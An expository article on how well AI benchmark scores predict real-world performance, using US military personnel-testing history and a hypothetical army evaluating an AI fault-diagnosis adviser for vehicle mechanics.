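# The predictive validity of AI benchmarks for performance in the field

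## What a benchmark score is asked to predict

The predictive validity of an AI benchmark is the degree to which scores on it forecast how well AI systems later perform in actual use. A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, with a fixed set of questions or tasks, a rule for marking the answers and, usually, a public ranking of the results. People use the scores to summarise what a model can do, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that they influence decisions about whether to adopt it. Whether they predict performance well enough to be used this way is an empirical question. Psychologists have a long-established method for answering such questions, developed largely for choosing soldiers and employees. They test people, let them do the job, measure how well they do it, and compare the results with the test scores.

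### From "90 percent" to "fit for the job"

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem that defines what the model must predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model has to name the digit, and the metric is the share of images it gets right, which is about 99.87 percent for current methods. Newer benchmarks often average scores across many problems, which makes the overall score harder to interpret. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simple average over all the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, favours models that are good at law, because MMLU has 1,763 questions on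 law and only 303 on chemistry.

In a hypothetical case, an army is considering an AI system that advises vehicle mechanics on fault diagnosis, and the supplier reports a score of 90 percent on a benchmark of 500 written questions about vehicle faults. The supplier has observed only that the system answered 450 questions correctly. Ordinary statistics can justify inferring that it would get about 90 percent of similar questions right, under conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka spell out. The questions must be independent of the model, which they are not if, for example, it was trained on them. They must be drawn independently from the same population as the new questions. There must also be enough of them. With 500 questions, sampling error alone is about 2.6 percentage points in either direction.

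The army, however, wants to know whether mechanics who use the system will find more faults, or find them sooner, in a workshop where the description of the fault is incomplete and the mechanic may ignore the advice. Adding more similar questions to the test cannot show this. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with additional assumptions A. Each assumption needs its own evidence.

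*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes measurements, evaluations and claims, which are often confused in discussions of scores. If a system solves 15 of 20 mathematical olympiad problems, its 75 percent score is a measurement. Interpreting that score as proficiency in competition algebra is an evaluation. Saying that the system can also solve the linear algebra exercises in a textbook is a claim, and saying that it has human-level mathematical reasoning is a far bigger one. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. The paper also distinguishes claims about things that can be observed directly, such as accuracy on the textbook exercises, from claims about abstractions such as reasoning.

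Given that distinction, the army can check whether two observable things, benchmark scores and workshop results, go together. It need not first settle what "diagnostic ability" is, or whether a machine can have it. Personnel testing has mostly worked this way. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a National Research Council review of US military research on job performance, argues that names like "ability test" and "intelligence test" have misled the public into thinking that scores have some inherent meaning. In practice their meaning comes from calculated relationships with other things, above all performance.

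A benchmark score is the *predictor*, and the measure of actual performance it is supposed to forecast is the *criterion*. The correlation between the two is the *validity coefficient*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect positive one. *Predictive validity* is how well scores taken before the work forecast performance measured later. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines that later performance as performance in real deployment.

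The fourth term is closely related to *concurrent validity*, which is how well scores agree with performance measured at about the same time. In a predictive study, as the testing organisation ACT (2017) describes it, an employer gives applicants the new test but still hires by résumé and interview. Perhaps six months later, it measures how well the people it hired are doing and correlates that with their test scores. In a concurrent study, the employer gives the test to its present staff and measures their work straight away. The mechanics' army could do a concurrent study quickly by running the benchmark on systems that its workshops already use. That would be cheaper, but it would not show directly that scores predict later performance.

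### What a correlation of .40 looks like

The National Research Council illustrates the validity coefficient with an invented sample of 400 people, each of whom has a test score and a later grade for job performance.

| Test score | Unacceptable performance | Adequate | Above average | Superior | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 47 | 40 | 11 | 2 | 100 |
| Middle | 16 | 144 | 24 | 16 | 200 |
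| High | 2 | 53 | 30 | 15 | 100 |
| All | 65 | 237 | 65 | 33 | 400 |

If the performance grades are numbered 1 to 4 and the score levels 1 to 3, the correlation between them is .40. The Council remarks that a coefficient of about this size would not be unusual in practice. Squared, it gives .16, so differences in test score account for about a sixth of the variation in performance. An employer who wants to avoid failures would still find the test very useful, because 47 of 100 low scorers performed unacceptably, compared with 2 of 100 high scorers. That difference would be hard to guess from the correlation alone.

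The coefficient also doesn't show where the benefit lies. The rate of unacceptable performance falls from 47 percent among low scorers to 8 percent among middle scorers and 2 percent among high scorers. The straight line that best fits the data (predicted grade = 1.265 + .45 × score level) spreads the improvement evenly. It predicts average grades of 1.72, 2.16 and 2.62 for the three groups, close to the actual averages of 1.68, 2.20 and 2.58. But the low scorers' average of 1.68 doesn't show that nearly half of them failed, or that two were superior.

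For this reason the Council recommends an *expectancy table*, which lists the estimated chance of reaching a given standard at each score level. Here the chance of adequate performance or better is 53 percent for low scorers, 92 percent for middle scorers and 98 percent for high scorers. The table shows errors in both directions. An employer who hired only high scorers would take on two people who performed inadequately and turn away 237 who would have done the job at least adequately.

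The coefficient also leaves out how good the test takers are as a group, because a correlation only compares them with one another. For anyone deploying AI, this is probably the most important omission. Suppose all 400 had performed one grade worse, with a new bottom grade for those already at "unacceptable". The correlation would still be exactly .40, although 302 of the 400 would now be unacceptable or worse. A benchmark could therefore rank AI systems correctly for a job that none of them can do.

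### Why the evidence comes from armed forces

To fill in a table like this with real people, someone has to test a great many of them, put them into comparable jobs and record what becomes of them. Few employers can. Armed forces test recruits by the hundred thousand, and they train them in standard courses that yield a grade for almost everyone. Those training grades were for decades the usual criterion in US military studies, because, the National Research Council reports, the data were credible, reasonably reliable and available. (Whether a training grade is a good stand-in for the job itself is another matter.)

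Mass testing began when the United States entered the First World War. A committee of psychologists under Robert Yerkes wrote the Army Alpha, a group test of verbal and numerical ability, general information and the ability to follow directions. Men who could not read English took a non-verbal version, the Army Beta. On Christmas Eve 1917, the army approved testing for all its men. *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* (Yerkes, 1918) reports that nearly 100,000 men were examined between October and December 1917, and 600,000 by the following July. By the National Research Council's count, about 1,750,000 men had taken one of the two tests by the end of the war. The Official ASVAB website gives 1.5 million.

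The army tested men in large numbers well before it validated the tests. In 1908 the French psychologist Alfred Binet had urged armies to test conscripts, but to run trials first to see whether the test identified the men who proved inefficient in service. Yerkes had the wider aim of placing every man properly, and was less willing to wait. He attributes the army's decision to extend the programme to favourable inspections and unspecified statistical data, but gives no figure for how well the scores predicted a man's later service. Historians have since doubted that the testing did much for the war effort.

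The programmes that followed are the source of most of the military evidence:

- The Army General Classification Test came into use in 1940 and went to over nine million recruits according to Thompson (2007), in *Enlisted Selection and Classification Tests*, or some 12 million according to the Official ASVAB site.
- From 1942 the Army Air Forces tested candidates for aircrew, and at one point sent a group into pilot training whatever their scores.
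- The Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) became the common screening test of all the services in July 1950.
- The Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) appeared in 1968, and since 1976 every service has used it both to accept recruits and to assign them to jobs; four of its subtests now make up the AFQT score.
- The Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement Project (JPM Project), begun in 1980, compared enlistment scores with measured performance on the job.

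AI has no comparable record. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) observes that industry tutorials teach readers to choose models by benchmark score, but the relationship between those scores and usefulness in later tasks remains "relatively unmapped". Often nobody has even checked whether a benchmark measures the ability in its title. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a 2025 review in which only 53.4 percent of benchmark papers offered any evidence on that point.

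### How AI models differ from recruits

The military methods assume that many separate people each take the test and then do the job. AI models violate this assumption in several ways.

**There are few test takers.** *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* covers 56 benchmarks but only 53 models, and *One Capability or Many?* describes a study of occupation-level benchmarks that had only ten. Numbers this small leave a correlation very uncertain. By the usual approximation, a coefficient of .40 from 400 people has a 95 percent confidence interval from about .31 to .48. With 53 test takers, the interval runs from about .15 to .60, and with ten it runs from −.31 to .82, which is wide enough to be almost uninformative. Small numbers also cause trouble inside the test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, warns that a shortened version can be unstable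 when researchers build it from few models or from models of similar ability. A model helps to validate a benchmark only if someone has also measured its work in the field. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard that listed more than 4,500 models, but an army choosing a system will have field measurements for a handful at best.

**Many of the models are related.** Those confidence intervals assume that each test taker is an independent case. But two recruits from the same town may have had the same teachers, and two models may share most of their training data, or one may be a modified version of the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models had more errors in common if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar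 in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their companies and architectures differed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Their errors correlated at .74 to .82, though some of that may reflect answers that had leaked into the training data. So 53 models provide less information than 53 unrelated people would, and it is hard to say how much less.

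**One model runs as many identical copies.** If an army takes on 100 high scorers from the invented table, about two will perform unacceptably, and their supervisors can retrain or reassign them. Suppose the same odds held for AI systems, and the army installed one high-scoring model in 100 workshops. If performance depended on the model alone, the expected number of failing workshops would still be two, but there would be a 98 percent chance that none failed and a 2 percent chance that all 100 did. The copies also don't solve the shortage of test takers. Results from 100 workshops would show precisely how well that one model performs, but they would amount to a single data point on whether the benchmark predicts performance.

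**A test that works for people may measure something else in a machine.** Developers have often reported their models' marks on examinations for humans; the technical report for OpenAI's GPT-4, for instance, set its results on the SAT, the law school admission test and others beside those of human candidates. Sühr and colleagues object that such tests are instruments calibrated on a particular population. In the standard model, a person's answer to question *i* is

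X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

where ξ is the underlying trait, λ<sub>i</sub> is the strength with which the question reflects it, α<sub>i</sub> is a constant and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. Scores are comparable between two groups only if people (or models) with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers in both, a property called *measurement invariance*. Personality tests show how it can fail. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers gave three language models a standard human questionnaire. The models tended to agree with statements and with their opposites alike, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. The usual check of internal consistency could look healthy all the same.

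Even if an army cares only whether a vehicle repair exam predicts performance, and not what the score reflects, it needs evidence from models to show that the exam works for them. A written test of automotive knowledge may predict a soldier's work partly because soldiers who know the answers have usually worked on engines, whereas a language model can learn the same answers from text alone. The correlation between test scores and job performance among soldiers is therefore not an estimate of the correlation among models. Researchers have to calculate that separately, using systems with both benchmark scores and workshop results on record.

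## From the deployment claim to a measure of field performance

Before researchers can correlate a benchmark with performance in the field, they have to decide what good performance is and how to measure it. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, calls this "criterion problem" one of the most important and most difficult in personnel research. Job performance can be measured in many ways, and there is usually no higher standard that would show which is right. Employers have mostly used whatever measures were available. The National Research Council lists attendance records, supervisors' ratings and training grades, and finds none of them a very convincing indicator of how well someone works. More careful researchers first write down exactly what the test is supposed to predict, and only then look for a measure of it.

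### Writing the claim

The supplier of the mechanics' adviser claims 90 percent on a written benchmark. The army needs a claim about its own workshops, which has to name the system, its users, their tasks, the conditions and the standard. Here is an invented one:

> When mechanics in their first three years of service use version 3 of the adviser on faults of unknown cause in light trucks, in unit workshops with the ordinary tools and manuals, they will find the true cause within an hour in at least 75 percent of cases. Without the adviser, they do so in 60 percent.

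Each part of this claim limits what the evidence will cover. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, results from version 3 may no longer apply. Advice that helps a novice may be useless to a mechanic with twenty years' experience, so the trial needs the kind of mechanics who will use the adviser. A workshop with no network connection may not be able to run it at all. The standard has two parts because the army needs to know both whether the adviser helps (75 percent against 60) and whether the result is good enough to rely on (75 percent, regardless of the earlier figure).

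The claim is about an observable outcome, finding faults within an hour, so the army needs evidence that benchmark scores predict it. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that an argument can also rely on an abstract quality, such as diagnostic skill. The army would then need evidence that the score demonstrates diagnostic skill and that diagnostic skill leads to good results in the workshop.

### Analysing the job

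A *job analysis* is a systematic account of what people in a job do and under what conditions. The National Research Council describes how analysts narrow this account down to a performance measure. They first list every task in the job. They then drop tasks that overlap, are going out of date or occur in only a few places. Next they remove any task they cannot test, perhaps because it is dangerous or needs expensive equipment. Finally, they turn a sample of the remaining tasks into test items.

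A task, in this sense, is a unit of work with a goal and a recognisable beginning and end, such as replacing an alternator. Keeping the trucks running isn't a task because it has no recognisable end. The armed forces have detailed lists of such tasks. The US Air Force's questionnaire for jet engine mechanics had 559 questions about the tasks they performed, and the Marine Corps divided the use of one grenade launcher into five tasks and 12 subtasks.

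Fault diagnosis is hard to analyse by observation, because complex troubleshooting happens mostly in the mechanic's head. Some critical tasks also come up so rarely that an observer could easily miss them.

Written records help, but they can be vague or biased. *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947) describes how psychologists in the wartime Army Air Forces studied the jobs of pilots, navigators, bombardiers and gunners. One source was the reports of the boards that dismissed cadets from flying training, which often gave "poor judgment" as the reason. When the psychologists asked what that meant, they found it covered flying into a storm, choosing the wrong field for an emergency landing and misjudging another aircraft's speed. Instructors also used stock phrases, and a board that wanted to dismiss a cadet had a reason to make the case look clear-cut. Two of the psychologists lived with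 the cadets and went through the first stage of pilot training, partly to see what such reports left out.

The mechanics' army could start from its repair orders. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that it has 2,000 from the past year. Of these, 1,200 were for routine servicing, where the adviser is no help, and 800 required the mechanic to find an unknown fault. Of the 800 faults, 400 were electrical, 240 were in the engine or fuel system and 160 were in the brakes or steering. An analyst would still have to talk to the mechanics, because "electrical fault" may be a stock phrase on repair orders, as "poor judgment" was.

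### Choosing the tasks

Even a short list of tasks is usually too long to test. For the JPM Project, the US Army began with about 800 tasks per job, according to the National Research Council. Three job experts struck out roughly half of them, and researchers then removed those that soldiers rarely performed, which left about 150. Fifteen more experts ranked these by importance in a European war, sorted them into 8 to 12 groups of similar tasks, and estimated how many soldiers out of ten could do each one. The researchers used this information to agree on 30 tasks, 15 of them suitable for a hands-on test.

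This is *purposive sampling*, in which experts choose the tasks they think should be in the test. The Council's committee would have preferred *stratified random sampling*, which divides the tasks into groups and draws at random within each. Only random sampling supports statements about the whole job with a known margin of error. The services mostly resisted it because they feared that chance would leave out something essential or that the test would look arbitrary to soldiers. Both worries are reasonable, but stratifying removes much of the risk of leaving out something essential. Random sampling also helps prevent biased selection when testing an AI system, since people who know which tasks the system does well may choose those tasks unintentionally, and a supplier may do so deliberately.

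The mechanics' army might draw 20 past faults at random from each of its three groups, making 60 in all. Brake and steering faults would then make up a third of the sample but only a fifth of the work. The army can correct for this difference when it adds up the results.

Test designers who want to rank people leave out tasks that everybody or nobody can do, because these don't separate one person from another. The JPM Project mostly did this. The National Research Council objected that the resulting scores showed who was better than whom but couldn't show who was competent. The army's claim has an absolute standard of 75 percent, so its sample has to include easy faults in the same proportion as they occur in the field. If a third of electrical faults in the field are flat batteries, a third of the electrical faults in the test should be too.

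### Ultimate, intermediate and immediate criteria

After choosing the tasks, the army has to decide what counts as doing them well. Thorndike's account of this problem is probably still the most useful one for AI, because the Army Air Forces were trying to predict something they could hardly observe.

Thorndike distinguishes three levels of criteria. The *ultimate criterion* is the final goal of selection or training. For a bombardier it might be to drop every bomb as precisely as possible on the designated target in combat, and for a gunner to score as many hits as possible on attacking fighters. Both examples are too simple, since the bombardier also had to fire a gun and the gunner had to help identify targets. The *immediate criterion* is the first measure available, such as whether a cadet passed primary pilot training. *Intermediate criteria*, such as results in advanced training, gunnery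 scores, or ratings by superior officers, come later and are usually closer to the final goal. Even ratings given in a combat theatre were intermediate, because the air force ultimately cared how well a man fought, not what his superiors thought of him.

Data on the ultimate criterion, performance in combat, were scarce. Men went into combat long after they took the tests, and psychologists reached the combat theatres only late in the war. The records they found there were incomplete, inconsistent and hard to use. Nobody could hold battle conditions constant either, so one crew might face heavier opposition or a more difficult target than another. Most of the research therefore relied on immediate and intermediate criteria, which nobody had correlated with performance in combat.

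How much this matters depends on what is wrong with the substitute. If the measure is only noisy, real relationships look weaker than they are, but a larger sample will still reveal them. A measure that consistently gives higher scores for the wrong thing is much worse. Thorndike gives the example of a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school but is useless for choosing combat gunners. The test's validity coefficient against grades would look good, and more data would make that estimate more precise without showing that the test fails to predict performance in combat.

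The opposite fault is *criterion deficiency*, in which the performance measure leaves out an important part of the job. (Its counterpart, contamination by things that are not part of the job, is a large subject and needs separate treatment.) A training grade based on written tests is deficient if the job requires handling equipment. In the workshop, a measure that counted only the faults found within the hour would leave out how many working parts the mechanic replaced while looking for them, so an adviser that told mechanics to replace every part in turn might score well.

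The National Research Council adds that deficiency does the most harm when the measure omits something the test would have predicted. Deficiency can also make one test look better than another. Suppose one benchmark rewards quick guesses and another rewards ruling out causes in a sensible order. If the army doesn't count wasted parts, it may choose the first.

### How the JPM Project measured performance

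The JPM Project was an attempt, on a scale no other employer has matched, to build a better criterion than training grades. It came about because a scoring error in the ASVAB let in about 250,000 recruits between 1976 and 1980 who would normally have failed. Congress wanted to know how this had affected job performance. The Department of Defense couldn't say, because its evidence that the ASVAB worked came mostly from training courses. In 1980 the department asked the services to find out whether they could measure performance on the job and link enlistment standards to it.

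More than 15,000 troops supplied performance data. By September 1989 the project had cost almost $28 million, and the National Research Council expected it to cost about $8 million more. The services developed hands-on tests for 28 occupations. Each test had about 15 tasks and took four to eight hours. Soldiers did real tasks with real equipment while a trained observer marked every step as pass or fail. A task could have from about ten to 150 steps.

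The Navy tested its machinist's mates aboard ship, in the engine room. In one task, an alarm signalled a loss of oil pressure in the main engine, and the sailor had to check the pumps, gauges and valves, find the cause, fix it if possible and report it. For steps the observer couldn't see, such as reading a gauge, the sailor touched the gauge and said what he had found. The same method would work just as well for a mechanic reading advice off a screen.

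Some tasks were too slow, costly or dangerous to perform in a test, so the Air Force devised the *walk-through performance test*, which combined hands-on tasks with interviews. The interviews also took place in a worklike setting with the equipment at hand, but the airman explained and gestured through the steps instead of carrying them out.

All these tests measured what people could do. The project deliberately left out how hard they usually tried, since the ASVAB doesn't measure motivation. *An Evaluation of Using Job Performance Tests to Validate ASVAB Qualification Standards* (Maier and Hiatt, 1984) draws the same distinction between *proficiency*, which people show when they know they are being tested, and typical performance in ordinary work. The difference could be large for the mechanics' adviser, because every mechanic will consult the system in a trial staged for that purpose,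 but some won't open it on a busy day in the workshop.

Maier and Hiatt's own study, an early trial of the method in the Marine Corps, offers two models for testing mechanics. Their test for automotive mechanics took up to three and a half hours and had four tasks, all on a Jeep: an engine tune-up, a check of the alternator and battery, wheel and brake maintenance, and the paperwork. This suited mechanics at that level, who mostly did routine work, but the test would be deficient for an adviser whose purpose is to find unknown faults. Their test for radio repairers is closer to what the army needs. Each man received ten defective circuit boards from equipment he had never worked on, with up to half an hour for each. He earned 2 points for identifying the symptom, 4 for the faulty circuit and up to 8 for the faulty component.

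The army could plant its 60 sampled faults in real trucks and score mechanics similarly, with points for identifying the system at fault and more for the exact part. It would also need some mechanics to work without the adviser. Such a trial would also fall short of the ultimate criterion because it wouldn't reproduce wartime conditions, though perhaps by less for mechanics than for infantry. Maier and Hiatt observe that the tasks in technical jobs are much the same in peace and war, and that mainly the working conditions change.

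### How good the cheaper measures were

Maier and Hiatt estimated that each of their performance measures cost at least about $360,000 to develop, administer and analyse. The JPM researchers therefore also gave many of the same soldiers cheaper measures, to see how closely these agreed with the hands-on scores. The results below come from the National Research Council.

| Cheaper measure | Where compared | Correlation with hands-on score | Mechanics |
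| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview about job tasks | 3 Air Force jobs | .54 to .81 | .54 (jet engines) |
| Written test of job knowledge | Army, Marine Corps and Navy jobs | .35 to .61 | .35 (Army vehicles) |
| Written test of course content | 9 Army jobs | .14 to .58 | .37 (Army vehicles) |
| Job-specific ratings | 9 Army jobs | .18 to .28 | .18 (Army vehicles) |

Ratings, the most widely used criterion in industrial research, agreed least with soldiers' observed performance. This agreement varied more in the Navy and Air Force, from .09 to .45. Vehicle mechanics showed the lowest agreement of any job for both the written test of job knowledge and the Army's ratings. An army that validated its adviser by asking workshop supervisors whether mechanics had improved would rely on the weakest measure in one of the jobs where that measure worked worst.

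Ratings may still be useful, because they may reflect effort, leadership and discipline, which the hands-on tests deliberately left out. A low correlation shows that two measures differ, and one may capture something real that the other misses. If the army cares whether mechanics will put up with the adviser month after month, a supervisor may know more about that than a four-hour test would show.

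A cheap measure can also be good enough if it leads to the same decision as an expensive one, even if the two don't agree closely. Maier and Hiatt worked out minimum ASVAB scores from recruits' results on hands-on and written proficiency tests, and arrived at 115 for radio repairers, 95 for mechanics and 85 for riflemen. The existing minimums, which were based on training grades, were 115, 90 and 80. For those jobs, training grades led to nearly the same minimums at a much lower cost.

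There is no such reassurance yet for the mechanics' adviser. The army could get some by measuring a small set of cases both ways, such as with a written exercise and a planted fault, before relying on the written exercise for the rest. It should be more cautious if the benchmark is also written. The JPM researchers found that the ASVAB predicted written tests of job knowledge better than hands-on tests in all 13 jobs where they compared the two. The Council attributes this partly to the paper-and-pencil format that the ASVAB shares with the written tests.

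### How task weights change the result

A hands-on test of many tasks needs a rule for combining the task scores into one. The choice of rule can determine whether an aptitude test appears to predict hands-on performance.

The Marine Corps's test for riflemen shows why. Experts set the weights according to each task's importance to the job, and live rifle fire alone had a weight of .25 in the total. The Council reports how each task correlated with the General Technical score, the combination of ASVAB subtests that the Marines used to assign men to the infantry:

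| Task | Correlation with General Technical score |
| --- | --- |
| Land navigation | .51 |
| Tactical measures (basic) | .38 |
| Communications | .30 |
| Light antitank weapon | .26 |
| Rifle, live fire | .13 |
| Hand grenades | .02 |

The aptitude test predicted map-reading much better than shooting. Its apparent validity would therefore rise if navigation counted for more and fall if shooting did, even with the same test and the same men.

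A calculation with just two of the tasks gives an idea of the size of the effect. If both scores are on the same scale and have weights *a* and *b*, the correlation of the aptitude test with the combined score is

(*a* × .51 + *b* × .13) / √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*abr*)

where *r* is the correlation between navigation and shooting. Assume that *r* is .30. With equal weights, the validity coefficient comes to .40. If navigation counts three times as much as shooting it is .48, and if shooting counts three times as much it falls to .26. Someone who wanted the aptitude test to look good could nearly double its validity by choosing the weights after seeing the data.

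Weights also affect absolute results. Suppose that mechanics with the adviser find 90 percent of electrical faults, 70 percent of engine and fuel faults and 50 percent of brake and steering faults. If the army weights the three groups by their share of the work, which was .5, .3 and .2, the overall success rate is 76 percent and the adviser just meets the 75 percent standard. If it decides that a missed brake fault is far more serious, and uses weights of .3, .2 and .5, the rate is 66 percent and the adviser fails. (With only 60 cases, sampling error would be about ten points in either direction, so neither figure would settle whether the adviser meets the standard.) Statistics can't determine which weights are right. The army has to decide what it wants from its workshops, and should do so before anyone sees a result.

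### Unreliable criteria and the correction for attenuation

Performance measures also contain error. A mechanic will do better on an easy set of faults than on a hard one, and may do better on Tuesday than on Monday. *Reliability* is the degree to which scores would stay the same with different tasks, observers or days. It runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for no error.

In the JPM Project, two services examined where the error came from. The observers contributed almost none, which surprised the National Research Council. It credits clear scoring forms that left little room for opinion. Much of the error came from which 15 or so tasks were in the test, so the remedy is to include more tasks. For machinist's mates in the engine room, the hands-on test had a reliability of .72. By the Spearman–Brown formula, twice as many comparable tasks would have raised it to about .84.

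Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, an effect known as *attenuation*. To estimate what the correlation would have been without it, divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second)

Among the same machinist's mates, the written test of job knowledge correlated .43 with the hands-on score. The National Research Council assumes a reliability of .85 for the written test, so correcting for measurement error in both tests raises the correlation to .43 / √(.72 × .85) = .55. Measurement error therefore explains only part of the disagreement between the two tests, and the rest reflects a difference between knowing the job and doing it.

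The same method shows that measurement error doesn't explain the pattern among the riflemen's tasks. Land navigation had the highest reliability, .73, while live fire's was only .45. Correcting each task for its own unreliability raises navigation's correlation with the aptitude score from .51 to .60 and live fire's from .13 to .19, so the gap between them grows slightly, from .38 to .41.

Whether to correct for measurement error depends on the question. Job knowledge and hands-on performance were both measures of how well someone did the job, and the researchers wanted to know if they reflected the same thing, so it made sense to remove the error from both. The army, however, will choose an AI system using its actual benchmark score, errors included, and correcting for those errors would exaggerate how well the score predicts performance in practice. Because the army wants to predict performance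 in general, not just the results of one trial, it should correct for error in the criterion only. If the benchmark correlated .40 with workshop results, and those results had a reliability of .64 (both numbers invented), the corrected correlation would be .40 / √.64 = .50.

Correction would be wrong if the question were only how well this benchmark predicts this trial. It is also risky without a sound estimate of the reliability, because an estimate that is too low makes the corrected correlation too high. The Council recommends always publishing the uncorrected figure beside the corrected one. It notes that a rough allowance is often enough, since the observed correlation is about 10 to 20 percent too low when the criterion's reliability is between .65 and .80.

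Corrected figures are also less stable, which is a serious problem when there are few AI systems to compare. For ten systems and a correlation of .40, the confidence interval is already very wide, and dividing by √.64 stretches it to between −.39 and 1.03, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correction also cannot fix deficiency. If the army's measure ignores wasted parts, correcting for unreliability only estimates how well the benchmark would predict a perfectly reliable version of the same incomplete measure.

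### Choosing a criterion for an AI system

People who evaluate AI systems can choose from several kinds of performance measure. Thorndike devised his three levels for aircrew, but they are easy to apply to AI evaluation.

| Criterion | For the mechanics' adviser | Level | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests passed | The adviser, working alone, names the fault in recorded cases | Immediate | The mechanic |
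| Expert grading | Senior mechanics grade its advice on real jobs | Intermediate | Whether anyone acts on the advice |
| Acceptance by the user | Mechanics follow its advice | Intermediate | Whether the advice was right |
| Outcomes | The truck is repaired and doesn't return with the same fault | Intermediate, close to ultimate | Wartime conditions, rare accidents |
| Harm | Wrong advice causes injury or damage | Part of the ultimate criterion | The benefits |

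Automatically marked tests are cheap and objective, and for software they can come quite close to the job, since a program that fails its tests is usually useless. As a criterion, though, they may be too similar to the benchmark. Thorndike mentions a gunnery test for choosing recruits that some observers thought was as close to combat firing as almost anything in the training course. He says it is futile to "validate" such a test against the training. Correlating the adviser's score on 500 written faults with its score on 60 more would be futile for the same reason.

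The observers in the hands-on tests judged one step at a time, using a clear form, and they agreed well. Expert grading has a poor reputation because of results like the Army's .18 for mechanics, but those were ratings of people's performance in their jobs. Senior mechanics who grade the adviser should probably work like the observers, by marking whether it asked for the right measurement, ruled out the obvious causes and named the right part. An overall grade out of ten would be quicker but less informative.

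Acceptance is an attractive measure because software can record it automatically, but it reflects mechanics' trust in the adviser as much as the quality of the advice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mechanics accept 80 of 100 suggestions and reject 20. Of the accepted suggestions, 15 are wrong, and of the rejected ones, 10 are right. The acceptance rate is 80 percent and the adviser's accuracy is 75 percent, but mechanics acted on correct advice in only 65 cases. A more persuasive adviser could raise the acceptance rate without improving either of the other two figures.

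The army is paying for outcomes, but they take the longest to arrive and depend on more than the adviser, including the mechanic's skill and the supply of spare parts. The comparison with mechanics who work without the adviser is therefore essential. The army might reasonably choose outcomes as its main criterion and use graded advice to find out why they were good or bad.

Harm has to be measured separately, because an average can hide it and a trial of ordinary size can miss it. If the adviser caused one dangerous brake failure in every 2,000 jobs (an invented rate), a trial of 500 jobs would have a 78 percent chance of recording none. Even after 500 jobs without one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 170. The army would therefore have to stage dangerous faults rather than wait for accidents. Where that was too risky on a real truck, it could use the Air Force's walk-through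 method and ask the mechanic, with the adviser's instructions on the screen, to show what he would do next.

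## Keeping the performance measure free of contamination

A supervisor who likes a mechanic may rate him highly whatever the state of his trucks. Psychologists call it *criterion contamination* when something other than job performance influences the performance measure. The National Research Council sees a risk of it in every kind of measure that the US military services used. Personal liking affects ratings, and a review the Council cites found that raters tend to give people of their own race higher marks. Training grades depend largely on written tests, so they may reward verbal ability more than the job does. People who talk well may do better in an interview about repairs than in doing them. Even in a hands-on test, an observer's marks might reflect a soldier's sex or appearance.

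A performance measure is contaminated if it includes something that isn't part of the job, and deficient if it leaves out part of the job. A measure can have both faults. A written test on brake repair is contaminated because it rewards reading skill, and deficient because it ignores skill with tools. AI papers usually also use "contamination" for *test-item leakage*, where a benchmark's questions appeared in a model's training data. That is a separate problem because the fault is in the predictor, not the performance measure.

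Random error differs from contamination because it doesn't repeat. In 1945, psychologists in the Army Air Forces had students drop practice bombs on a desert target, and controlled the aircraft, pilot, bombsight and altitude. Thorndike reports that the students' accuracy on odd-numbered missions correlated only .05 with their accuracy on even-numbered ones. No aptitude test could have predicted such scores, and in a large sample none would have appeared to. A contaminant such as reading skill, by contrast, affects scores every time. Someone who reads well will do well on Monday's written test and again on Friday's, so a badly contaminated measure can look very reliable.

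### When the test shares the contaminant

Contamination does most harm when the contaminant also affects the predictor. Thorndike discusses flying schools, some of which dismissed cadets more readily than others. If high and low scorers on an aptitude test are spread randomly among the schools, a cadet's chance of dismissal depends partly on which school he attended. This slightly weakens the correlation between test and outcome but does no other damage. If researchers are comparing two training methods and each school uses only one, however, a difference in strictness between the schools would look exactly like a difference between the methods. Similarly, an aptitude test would seem more predictive than it is if the high scorers had all gone to the lenient schools.

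The worst case is Thorndike's example of a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school but not success in combat. If students answer written questions, their grades reflect verbal skill as well as gunnery skill, and the vocabulary test might predict only the verbal part. Thorndike had no data showing that this had happened, but the wartime programmes could seldom rule it out. According to the National Defense Research Committee's *Human Factors in Military Efficiency* (1946), psychologists had devised too many of their proficiency measures for use in schools and training.

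Something close to Thorndike's case did occur at a Navy school for gunner's mates, the sailors who maintain a ship's guns. Frederiksen (1984), in *The Real Test Bias*, recalls that during the war the best predictors of grades there were tests of verbal ability and reading, although the job consisted largely of taking guns apart and putting them back together. The school taught by lecture and demonstration and graded its students with written tests. Frederiksen's team introduced practical tests on real guns. Students did badly at first, and the instructors complained that the tests were too hard. The school soon cut back the lectures, and students spent their time practising on the guns. Tests of mechanical aptitude and mechanical knowledge then became the best predictors of grades, and the verbal tests lost much of their validity.

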